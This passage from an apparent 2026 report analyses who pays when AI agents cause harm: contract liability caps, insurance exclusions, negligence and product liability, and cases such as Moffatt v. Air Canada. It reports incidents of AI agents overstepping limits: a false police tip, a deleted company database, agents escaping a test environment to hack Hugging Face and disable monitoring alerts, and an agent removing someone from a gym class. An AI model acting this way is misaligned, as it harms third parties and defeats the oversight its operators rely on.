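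Yet Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and didn't tell the police until 7 October. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). That limited the damage but also made it unlikely that anyone would ask who had sent the tip. If Anthropic had deleted the test's records after 30 days, it might never have discovered the tip.

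Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incidents it covers, including this one, as having minimal real-world impact. The company briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Nobody disputed that Anthropic had to explain the incidents, but it could do so only after it noticed them. Crane noticed the deletion at PocketOS within minutes because the company had lost its own data. In Philadelphia, the false tip sat among the spam, and the police had no sign that it came from an AI model until Anthropic told them.

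## How contracts and insurance move the risk

Anthropic had no contract with the Philadelphia police, but most companies behind a commercial agent have contracts with their direct suppliers and customers. These contracts set in advance how much each company will pay another when something goes wrong. Insurance may then cover some of the remaining loss.

### What the standard terms contain

The clauses that matter most are liability caps and indemnities. A liability cap limits how much one party must pay the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs when an outsider makes a claim.

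The table compares the standard business terms of two model providers and two agent builders. It draws on OpenAI's services agreement and *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* for Cursor, and Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), which cover Windsurf.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anysphere | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
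| Version | Agreement: 1 May 2025; service terms: 13 November 2026 | 17 June 2025 | No date | 15 January 2026 |
| What the customer answers for | The agent's actions and payments, and supervising it | Judging outputs and when a person should review them | Use of suggestions, and any code that runs automatically | All use of the service, and checking outputs |
| Promise about performance | Matches its documentation | None | Largely matches its documentation | None |
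| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | None |
| Outsiders' claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Its applications and content; prohibited uses | Its inputs; prohibited uses | Its data; prohibited uses | Its data, negligence and prohibited uses; combinations with other products |

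The date for Anthropic comes from *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. OpenAI has a newer agreement, dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* reports that this agreement still has a 12-month cap and quotes the same exceptions to it. Anysphere's agreement lists a SpaceX company as an affiliate, so it probably dates from after SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026.

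All four companies hold the customer responsible for how it uses the product. OpenAI is the most explicit about agents. It says the customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, is responsible for what the agent does, and must supervise it as closely as the possible consequences require.

A model provider's customer is often an agent builder. Under an undated xAI agreement, xAI has no direct contract with the people who use a builder's product, and the builder is responsible to xAI for them. Tool providers can set similar terms. The web hosting company Vercel now holds customers responsible for actions that connected third-party tools take in their accounts. A hotel that signed terms like these with its agent builder and its reservation company would be responsible for the agent under both contracts. Contractually, then, most of the responsibility ends up with the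 deployer.

The suppliers promise to cover only intellectual-property claims, such as a photographer's complaint that an agent copied a picture. This promise is weaker for agents because nearly every agent combines a model with something else. OpenAI excludes outputs that a customer uses in combination with other companies' products, and Anthropic excludes claims that arise from such a combination.

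Customers can owe far more because they promise to cover some claims against the provider. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer covers outsiders' claims related to the applications it builds, and the liability cap doesn't apply. If a hotel guest sued OpenAI over an agent that another company had built on GPT, that company might have to pay the damages and OpenAI's legal fees. Anthropic asks for less, since its customers cover claims about their inputs or about uses that break its rules.

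### A $500,000 loss

Suppose a hotel pays the builder of its AI agent $2,400 a year, and the agent cancels most of the summer's bookings, costing the hotel $500,000. If the contract caps the builder's liability at 12 months' fees, the hotel can recover at most $2,400 from the builder, or 0.48% of the loss.

Other terms would give it even less. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, for customers who sign up online without a business agreement, set the cap at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. That would be $1,200 here. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap for trial versions of its services at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

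The hotel might not get the $2,400, because all four business agreements restrict claims for lost profits. Anysphere's agreement also rules out claims for lost data, and its exception for gross negligence applies only to the liability cap. A customer could prove gross negligence and still recover nothing for a deleted database, unless the law overrode the exclusion. Anysphere makes customers solely responsible for the effects of letting Cursor run code without review, which could have been decisive for PocketOS if it had turned that feature on.

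The builder could try to recover the $2,400 it paid the hotel from the model provider. Suppose the builder has 1,000 customers like the hotel and pays the provider $600,000 a year. A liability cap of 12 months' fees would cover the hotel's whole loss, but the builder can't claim the rest of that loss on the hotel's behalf.

If the same fault hit all 1,000 customers, they would lose $500 million in total. The builder would owe them up to $2.4 million, of which it could recover at most $600,000 from the provider. The provider would bear no more than 0.12% of the loss. In the earlier example with two precautions, a company had to bear more than 56% of a loss before its own precaution saved it money. With caps like these, fear of losing customers is a much stronger reason to take care than the contract is.

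Pursuing the claim may also cost more than $2,400. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cognition send disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and under Cognition's terms each side pays its own lawyers. Anysphere uses the courts in Texas, but it and Anthropic rule out class actions, in which many customers sue together. Arbitration can also leave other customers unaware of the failure.

### When the cap doesn't hold

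A contract binds only the parties to it. If the agent told a guest with a nut allergy that a dish was safe, and the guest became seriously ill, the guest would not be bound by a cap the hotel had accepted. The guest could seek the full loss from the hotel, the builder or the model provider, but would still need legal grounds. If the hotel had to pay the guest $500,000, it would again recover at most $2,400 from the builder.

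A customer can also sometimes recover more than the cap. OpenAI and Anysphere lift it for gross negligence, which means extreme carelessness. To prove this, the hotel would probably need records of what the supplier knew and ignored, which the supplier holds. All four companies also limit their liability only as far as the law allows, because some laws don't let a company contract out of certain duties.

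### Better terms for larger customers

TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre compared AI companies' contracts in March 2025 and found that 88% of the vendors capped their own liability and 33% covered customers against intellectual-property claims. By that standard, the four agreements in the table are fairly generous. But the figures are from well before the latest agent products and aren't weighted by vendors' sales.

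Larger customers get better terms, at least in some respects. Anysphere's business agreement doubles the liability cap from six months' fees to 12, adds an exception for gross negligence and covers intellectual-property claims, which its online terms don't. The online terms also make users bear all the risks of the agent's suggestions. Anysphere added that clause in June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025).

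Some customers can also change the standard wording. Cognition and Anysphere let a signed order form override their general terms. A version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers adds limits on how OpenAI may use their data, but it leaves the customer solely responsible for its use of the outputs. This suggests buyers can win concessions on data more easily than on who is liable for mistakes. But the evidence is thin because companies rarely publish the liability caps they negotiate.

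### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

A hotel's insurance may not cover the losses that its suppliers won't. General liability insurance mainly covers claims for injuries and damaged property, professional liability insurance covers clients' losses from mistakes in a service, and cyber insurance covers events such as data breaches. According to the law firm Fenwick, such policies used to cover some AI risks without mentioning AI, which left the limits of the cover unclear. Insurers are now setting those limits explicitly, more often by excluding AI risks than by adding cover for them.

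In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, an association of US insurance agents, the definition of generative AI includes any system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", which would apply to the models behind AI agents.

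Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes. More insurers are applying to state regulators for permission to use them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An insurer that applies may not have added the exclusion to any policy, so it is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies and that most clients haven't checked theirs.

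If the hotel's policy had the ISO exclusion, the insurer could refuse to cover the allergic guest's injury because it arose from an AI agent's answer. It would be harder to decide whether the exclusion applied if a waiter had given the answer after reading an AI summary of the menu. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. The guest who had to pay for another room had no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy might not have covered that loss even without an exclusion.

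Cyber insurance has a similar difficulty. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack. An agent that deletes a database using a valid token hasn't broken in, so the deletion may not count as one. Jones Day thinks cyber or property policies could still pay for business interruptions involving AI, such as the failure of a logistics platform. A business therefore has to read all its policies together to find out whether it is covered.

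### Insurance written for agents

Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), thinks that most companies have not replaced the missing cover with a policy specifically for AI. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it has a commercial interest in this gap in cover.

Some start-ups want to sell this cover. Harbor, in San Francisco, raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that monitors agents can learn how often they nearly cause a loss, which it couldn't learn from application forms. It would also have a financial reason to prevent losses. But $10 million is only enough to pay 20 losses of $500,000, so an insurer of that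 size would need backing from larger companies.

To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how much they will cost. Suppose the hotel's agent handles 10,000 requests a year and moves the wrong booking once in every 1,000, at an average cost of $200. Those mistakes would cost $2,000 a year. A one in 1,000 chance each year of a $500,000 loss would add $500. To cover these losses and its own costs, the insurer would have to charge more than $2,500 a year, which is more than the hotel pays for the agent.

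An insurer can count the small mistakes fairly easily, but the risk of a rare disaster is harder to estimate. If 1,000 hotels used the agent for a year without a major loss, the true yearly risk for each could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would raise the $500 to $1,500. The insurer can narrow the range by finding out which actions the agent can take without approval, how much a single action could cost and whether anyone could undo it. Hinton reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, an insurer won't learn much about this risk from its usual questions about passwords and firewalls.

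An insurer could also require a certificate from an independent tester, though the certificate would go out of date whenever someone changed the agent's configuration. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives customers copies of independent audit reports on request, but those reports cover security, not how well an agent does its work.

### Many policies on the same models

Insurers normally rely on most customers not having losses in the same year. If 1,000 insured hotels use one model, a single fault could cost the insurer $500 million. An insurer can limit how many policies it sells to customers who use the same model, much as property insurers limit how many houses they cover on one flood plain. That is harder when most agents rely on three model families, and harder still when a product's name doesn't show which model it uses, as with Composer 2.

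Liability caps also affect which insurers face this risk. The builder in the example owes its 1,000 hotel customers no more than $2.4 million, so its insurer faces only a small loss from their claims. Most of the loss falls on the hotels and their insurers, who know less about the model than the builder does.

### Should companies settle it among themselves?

Economists and lawyers call this private ordering, in which companies divide risks by contract instead of following a general rule. The main argument for it is that customers have very different amounts at stake. If a supplier had to cover every loss in full, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $500,000 would add at least $500 to the price of a $2,400 subscription. A customer with only $10,000 at stake would have an expected loss of $10 but might have to pay the same higher price. A cap on the supplier's liability keeps the price low for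 that customer, and the hotel can buy insurance if it wants more protection.

Contracts can also be tailored to each supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues criticise large providers for offering most customers take-it-or-leave-it terms. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin largely accepts their analysis but says this criticism may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate a separate contract for every link in a supply chain that keeps changing. A hotel that pays $2,400 a year would probably spend more than that on lawyers to negotiate its own contract.

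This argument is weaker if customers can't judge the risk they accept. The hotel doesn't know how often the model confuses two guests, and some contracts make it harder to find out. Cognition prohibits customers from publishing benchmarks of its services, and Anysphere allows them to do so only if they include enough information for others to repeat the tests. Suppliers can also change the terms later, as Anthropic may do with 30 days' notice. Letting the parties divide the risk themselves therefore works best for large companies that can test an agent, negotiate and buy insurance.

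Allocating risk by contract works worst for the guest, who had no part in any of these contracts. The companies can agree on a cheap product with little protection, leaving people who never agreed to it to bear some of the losses. The guest can still claim the full loss from the hotel. But if the hotel has few assets and its insurer refuses to pay, the guest may depend on being able to sue the builder or the model provider as well.

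## Who pays under liability law

The allergic guest who fell ill after the hotel's AI agent called a dish safe needs a legal ground for suing each company, including the hotel, the agent builder and the model provider. The main grounds are negligence, product liability and a company's responsibility for those who act on its behalf. If several companies are liable, joint and several liability may let the guest collect the full damages from whichever one can pay.

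Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so lawyers also rely on cases about chatbots and other software:

| Case | Court and latest stage | What the AI system did | Does it concern an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal; decided February 2024 | Gave a customer wrong information about a refund | No, a chatbot |
| Mobley v. Workday | US district court, Northern California; pending, with a dispute over class certification in November 2026 | Screened job applications | No, but it influenced decisions |
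| Garcia v. Character Technologies | US district court, central Florida; most claims survived a first challenge in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 | Conversed with a teenager | No, a chatbot |
| Ruling on Google's AI summaries | A German court; June 2026 | Summarised search results | No |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit; ruled August 2026 and returned the case to the lower court | Shopped on Amazon for users | Yes |
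| California v. OpenAI Foundation | San Francisco Superior Court; filed 16 November 2026 | Broke into another company's servers | Yes |

Neither of the two agent cases has produced a ruling on who must compensate an injured person.

### The business that uses the agent

The hotel is usually the easiest company to hold liable. A booking is a contract, so the guest who had to pay for another room could claim the cost from the hotel without proving that anyone was careless.

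*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the closest decided case. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after their trip. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 plus interest and fees. The tribunal also rejected the argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) attributes those words to the airline, but they are the tribunal's summary of what the airline seemed to be arguing.

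The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the case doesn't show whether a customer could also hold the chatbot's supplier liable.

In the German case, Google provided both the model and the product. It argued that users could check the summaries and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A court might also reject a similar defense from a hotel that warned guests to double-check its agent's answers.

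### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the guest must show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes a standard test for reasonable care, named after the American judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which:

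B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose the agent builder could pay $20,000 a year to have its agent check every allergy question against a list of ingredients. The builder has 1,000 hotel customers, and the check would remove a one in 1,000 yearly risk of a $500,000 injury at each. It would prevent an expected $500,000 in harm a year, so leaving it out would be careless. At a single hotel, it would prevent only $500 in expected harm a year, so the hotel wouldn't have to spend $20,000 on its own check. The hotel might still be careless if it didn't have the waiter confirm the answer, which costs almost nothing.

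Companies can't easily defend themselves by saying that AI is unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law generally requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. A builder that knows its agent sometimes invents answers can foresee a wrong answer about food.

Proving that carelessness caused the injury is often harder. Suppose better testing would have had a 40% chance of catching the fault. Under the usual rule, the guest would get nothing, because the guest must show that care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In some medical cases, courts instead award a share of the loss equal to the chance that proper care would have prevented it. Here the guest would get 40% of the loss, or $200,000. Herbosch suggests extending this approach to AI.

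A person harmed by an AI agent may not need to examine the model's internal workings to show fault. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, notes that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for foundation models. If a model did something close to a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect, a jury could hear the case without further proof of carelessness.

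Another gap in negligence law is that American courts often refuse to let people recover purely financial losses from a company they have no contract with. That would make it hard for the car rental companies that lost bookings at PocketOS to sue Anthropic for negligence. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

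### Product liability and component makers

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. In the United States, a maker is strictly liable (liable even without fault) for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked part. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Herbosch observes that most AI errors come from training and would therefore usually count as design defects. The injured person would then have to prove much the same things as in a negligence claim.

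To hold the model provider liable, the guest could argue that the model is a component of the agent. The maker of a component is generally liable if the component itself was defective. It can also be liable if the component was sound but the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a finished product that was defective. Without these limits, a company that sold ordinary bolts could be liable for every badly designed machine that used them.

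A judge applied this reasoning to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She also sued Google, alleging that the company had helped build its own technology into the app. In May 2025, the judge allowed the product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker.

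At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app, and because the case settled, no jury will decide who was right. The order therefore shows that a claim against a company further up the chain can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that it can win.

It also gives model providers a reason not to get involved in building their customers' agents. A provider that only rents out its model and doesn't know about the hotel has a better defence than one whose engineers helped design the agent, even though those engineers might have noticed the missing allergy check. Staying uninvolved wouldn't protect a provider whose model was itself defective, but the guest would have to show what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model that answers most questions correctly.

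Agents that call on other agents complicate this further. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that the law on components rests on the assumption that someone chose the parts in advance. If the hotel's agent selected another company's agent during the conversation and passed it the allergy question, a court would have to decide whether the builder had assembled a product from parts it did not choose.

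### Whose agent is it?

Employers must pay for harm their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, and a business can similarly be responsible for an agent, meaning a person or company that acts for it with its authority. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. The usual rule also requires someone to have committed a wrong, which software can't do.

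In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that software from Workday, a supplier of human resources systems, discriminated against applicants at many employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed with the claim that the company itself had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of screening applicants. If that theory succeeds, applicants can sue the supplier directly under federal discrimination law. The theory might not apply to a hotel's agent, because discrimination statutes specifically extend an employer's duties to its agents.

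In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

Workday's latest defence relies on the number of companies involved. On 10 November, it asked Lin not to let applicants sue as classes and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The company argued that two companies had built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer switches them on and sets them up. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If Lin agrees that these differences matter too much for a single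 case, applicants could still sue individually, but few would find it worth the cost.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns a real agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user tells it to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and in March 2026 Amazon won an injunction under the federal computer hacking law and a similar California law.

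The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant.

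The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other kinds of cases. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) suggests that the result could differ for an agent that contacts a website from its maker's own servers. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the ruling with much confidence.

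The decision may also increase the risk for users. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting alongside McCarthy, wonders whether Amazon could now sue its own customers for using agents. Users may know far less than Perplexity about what the assistant does on their behalf.

### One company paying for the others

Suppose a court finds all three companies liable for the allergic guest's $500,000 injury. It attributes 20% of the fault to the hotel, 50% to the builder and 30% to the model provider, but the builder has only $50,000. The result depends on whether each company owes only its own share:

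| Rule | Guest receives | Hotel pays | Builder pays | Provider pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its share | $300,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Joint and several; provider covers the shortfall | $500,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Joint and several; hotel and provider split the shortfall by fault | $500,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 | $270,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the guest could collect the whole $500,000 from the provider, which could then seek contributions from the others. This protects the guest if one of the companies is insolvent. States differ in how far they apply the rule. California applies it to losses such as medical costs and missed earnings, but each company owes only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

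Under the rule, the guest must still prove a case against the provider. A company that isn't itself liable owes nothing, however rich it is. Srinivasan adds that without records of the exchanges between different companies' agents, a court may have no basis for dividing the fault. Indemnities in the companies' contracts can then shift the final cost again.

### California's case against OpenAI

*California v. OpenAI Foundation* is the most serious legal test so far of what a company owes others for the actions of its agents. The state sued after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".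 It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face hack over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

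The state is suing under its unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights a community shares. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, repay improperly obtained money and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If 80 incidents counted as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people a misleading statement reached. Still, the court orders the state is seeking may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

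The case won't settle how to divide liability along a supply chain, because OpenAI trained the models, built the agents and ran the tests. The case also isn't a claim for damages by Hugging Face, whose investigation found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a case like Moffatt's, an airline in California couldn't argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

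AB 316 creates no new right to sue, and it leaves other defences in place. A company can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. In the allergic guest's case, the hotel might blame the builder for leaving out a check, the builder might blame the model, and the provider might blame the hotel for an outdated menu.

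Srinivasan objects that when several companies' agents interact, the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The law's wording seems broad enough to take the defence away from all of them, as long as the plaintiff alleges that each company's system caused the harm. But it doesn't help courts divide the damages among the companies. Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers require companies to record every handoff between agents. Lawmakers could also have courts presume that the developer of the agent that assigned the work is mainly responsible, unless the developer proves otherwise.

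### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to hold companies further up the chain liable. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, while the older rules continue for earlier products. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the directive treats software as a product and its developers as manufacturers. They are liable without proof of fault if a defective product injures a person, damages personal property or destroys data that the person doesn't use for work.

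The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use. An online service can count as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. That could include a model that the builder rents over the internet. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can limit that claim.

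Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. A company that retrained an open-weight model for its own agent could fall under this rule, but the hotel probably wouldn't become a manufacturer just by writing instructions for an agent it had bought. The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity, so an injured person may sometimes be able to sue only the company that put an open-weight model into a product. The directive places most of the responsibility on the companies that make the product, while the companies' contracts place most of it on the deployer.

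It also addresses the difficulty of getting evidence. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, so an agent builder could no longer defeat a claim just by withholding its logs. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least likely to be right.

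The directive still wouldn't cover many of the losses that agents cause. Only people can claim, not companies, so PocketOS couldn't have used it to recover the cost of its database. The stranded guest couldn't use it to recover the price of a room, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Even the allergic guest's claim might be disputed, since the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. The builder could argue that its agent gave bad information, and the guest could reply that software that invents ingredients is defective. Manufacturers can also usually escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

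Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that might not allow them to order a company to disclose its records.

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

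Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company has to stand by what its human staff write and sign, so a more lenient rule for AI would reward it for replacing them. Schneier's rule also gives an injured person an obvious party to claim against. The same argument supports making the hotel pay the guest first, but it doesn't show that the hotel should bear the final cost of a fault in someone else's model.

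Herbosch puts more of the burden on developers, because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. Users should answer for more of the harm the better they understand the risk. There is a good case for holding a doctor liable if they know an AI tool's error rate and follow the tool without using medical judgement. The case against the hotel is much weaker, because it can't find out how often its agent invents ingredients. Lior similarly gives leading AI companies primary responsibility, with deployers paying a share when their own choices contributed to the harm.

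Some lawyers and politicians would go further and make developers strictly liable, which means responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would do this. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Strict liability would fill that gap and give developers a reason to take precautions that a court might never learn they had skipped.

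Courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios. Injured people would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable precautions are. Calo thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

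Ramakrishnan defends negligence on the merits, partly because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring other people benefits worth $300 million and cause $150 million of harm despite reasonable care. The net gain from releasing it would be $250 million, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $50 million and wouldn't release it, while one liable only for negligence would. If the benefits to others were only $20 million, however, the release would do $30 million more harm than good, and of the two rules only strict liability would prevent it. Which rule is better therefore depends on the size of the benefits and harms, which nobody knows well.

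Blycha and colleagues object that strict liability for deployers may lead businesses to avoid using agents at all if they cannot control or insure the risk. Herbosch suggests a narrower change, with courts treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Developers would then be strictly liable for that kind of error, while negligence law would still apply to users who knowingly took risks.

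Overall, Herbosch thinks existing law needs adjustment, not replacement. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who brings cases against AI companies, similarly told Axios that product liability and consumer protection law can cover much of what is needed. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, above all for model developers. The cases so far fit Rossini's view slightly better, since none has ended in a judgment against a model provider for harm done through another company's product, but they don't show that such a claim would fail.

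### When liability discourages testing

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating new risks, or publishing what they find, because the results could help someone sue them. For example, if the model provider measured how often its model invents ingredients, the guest's lawyers could use the results to prove that the provider knew of the danger, instead of having to prove that it should have known.

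California's case shows that staying silent is risky too. Boone reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own finding that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring itself. The state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too few incidents. A company facing both risks has a reason to publish the problems it already knows about, but less reason to look for others.

Courts could reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as negligence. The guest would still have to show what the missing test would have found, which may be impossible without running it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate, and wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

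### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The White House has so far preferred lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argues that existing liability law works better than regulation. Legal experts doubt this, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc. For example, the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

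On 9 October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and warned that it wouldn't tolerate delays. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Their standard is closer to negligence than to Trahan's strict liability.

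Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, objects to describing agents as independent actors. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he said that they are tools, and that nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what it was told. According to Hennis, Ferguson also said that audit trails from supposed cases of AI escaping control showed the systems had followed instructions. Ferguson's remarks have no legal force and leave open whose instructions count. Reuters took him to mean the developers' instructions, while Hennis argues that inside a business the instructions often come from the deployer's own staff.

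The principle works less well when an agent carries out a reasonable request in a harmful way. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user had not asked it to do either, and the developer probably did not know about the gym.

A lawsuit also needs someone with enough at stake to sue. Moffatt went to a tribunal over about C$650, but many people wouldn't, and the person who lost a place in the fitness class had even less to gain. If an agent causes thousands of small losses, the companies behind it may never pay for most of them unless the victims can sue together or a public authority sues on their behalf.

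## What regulators require of each company in the chain

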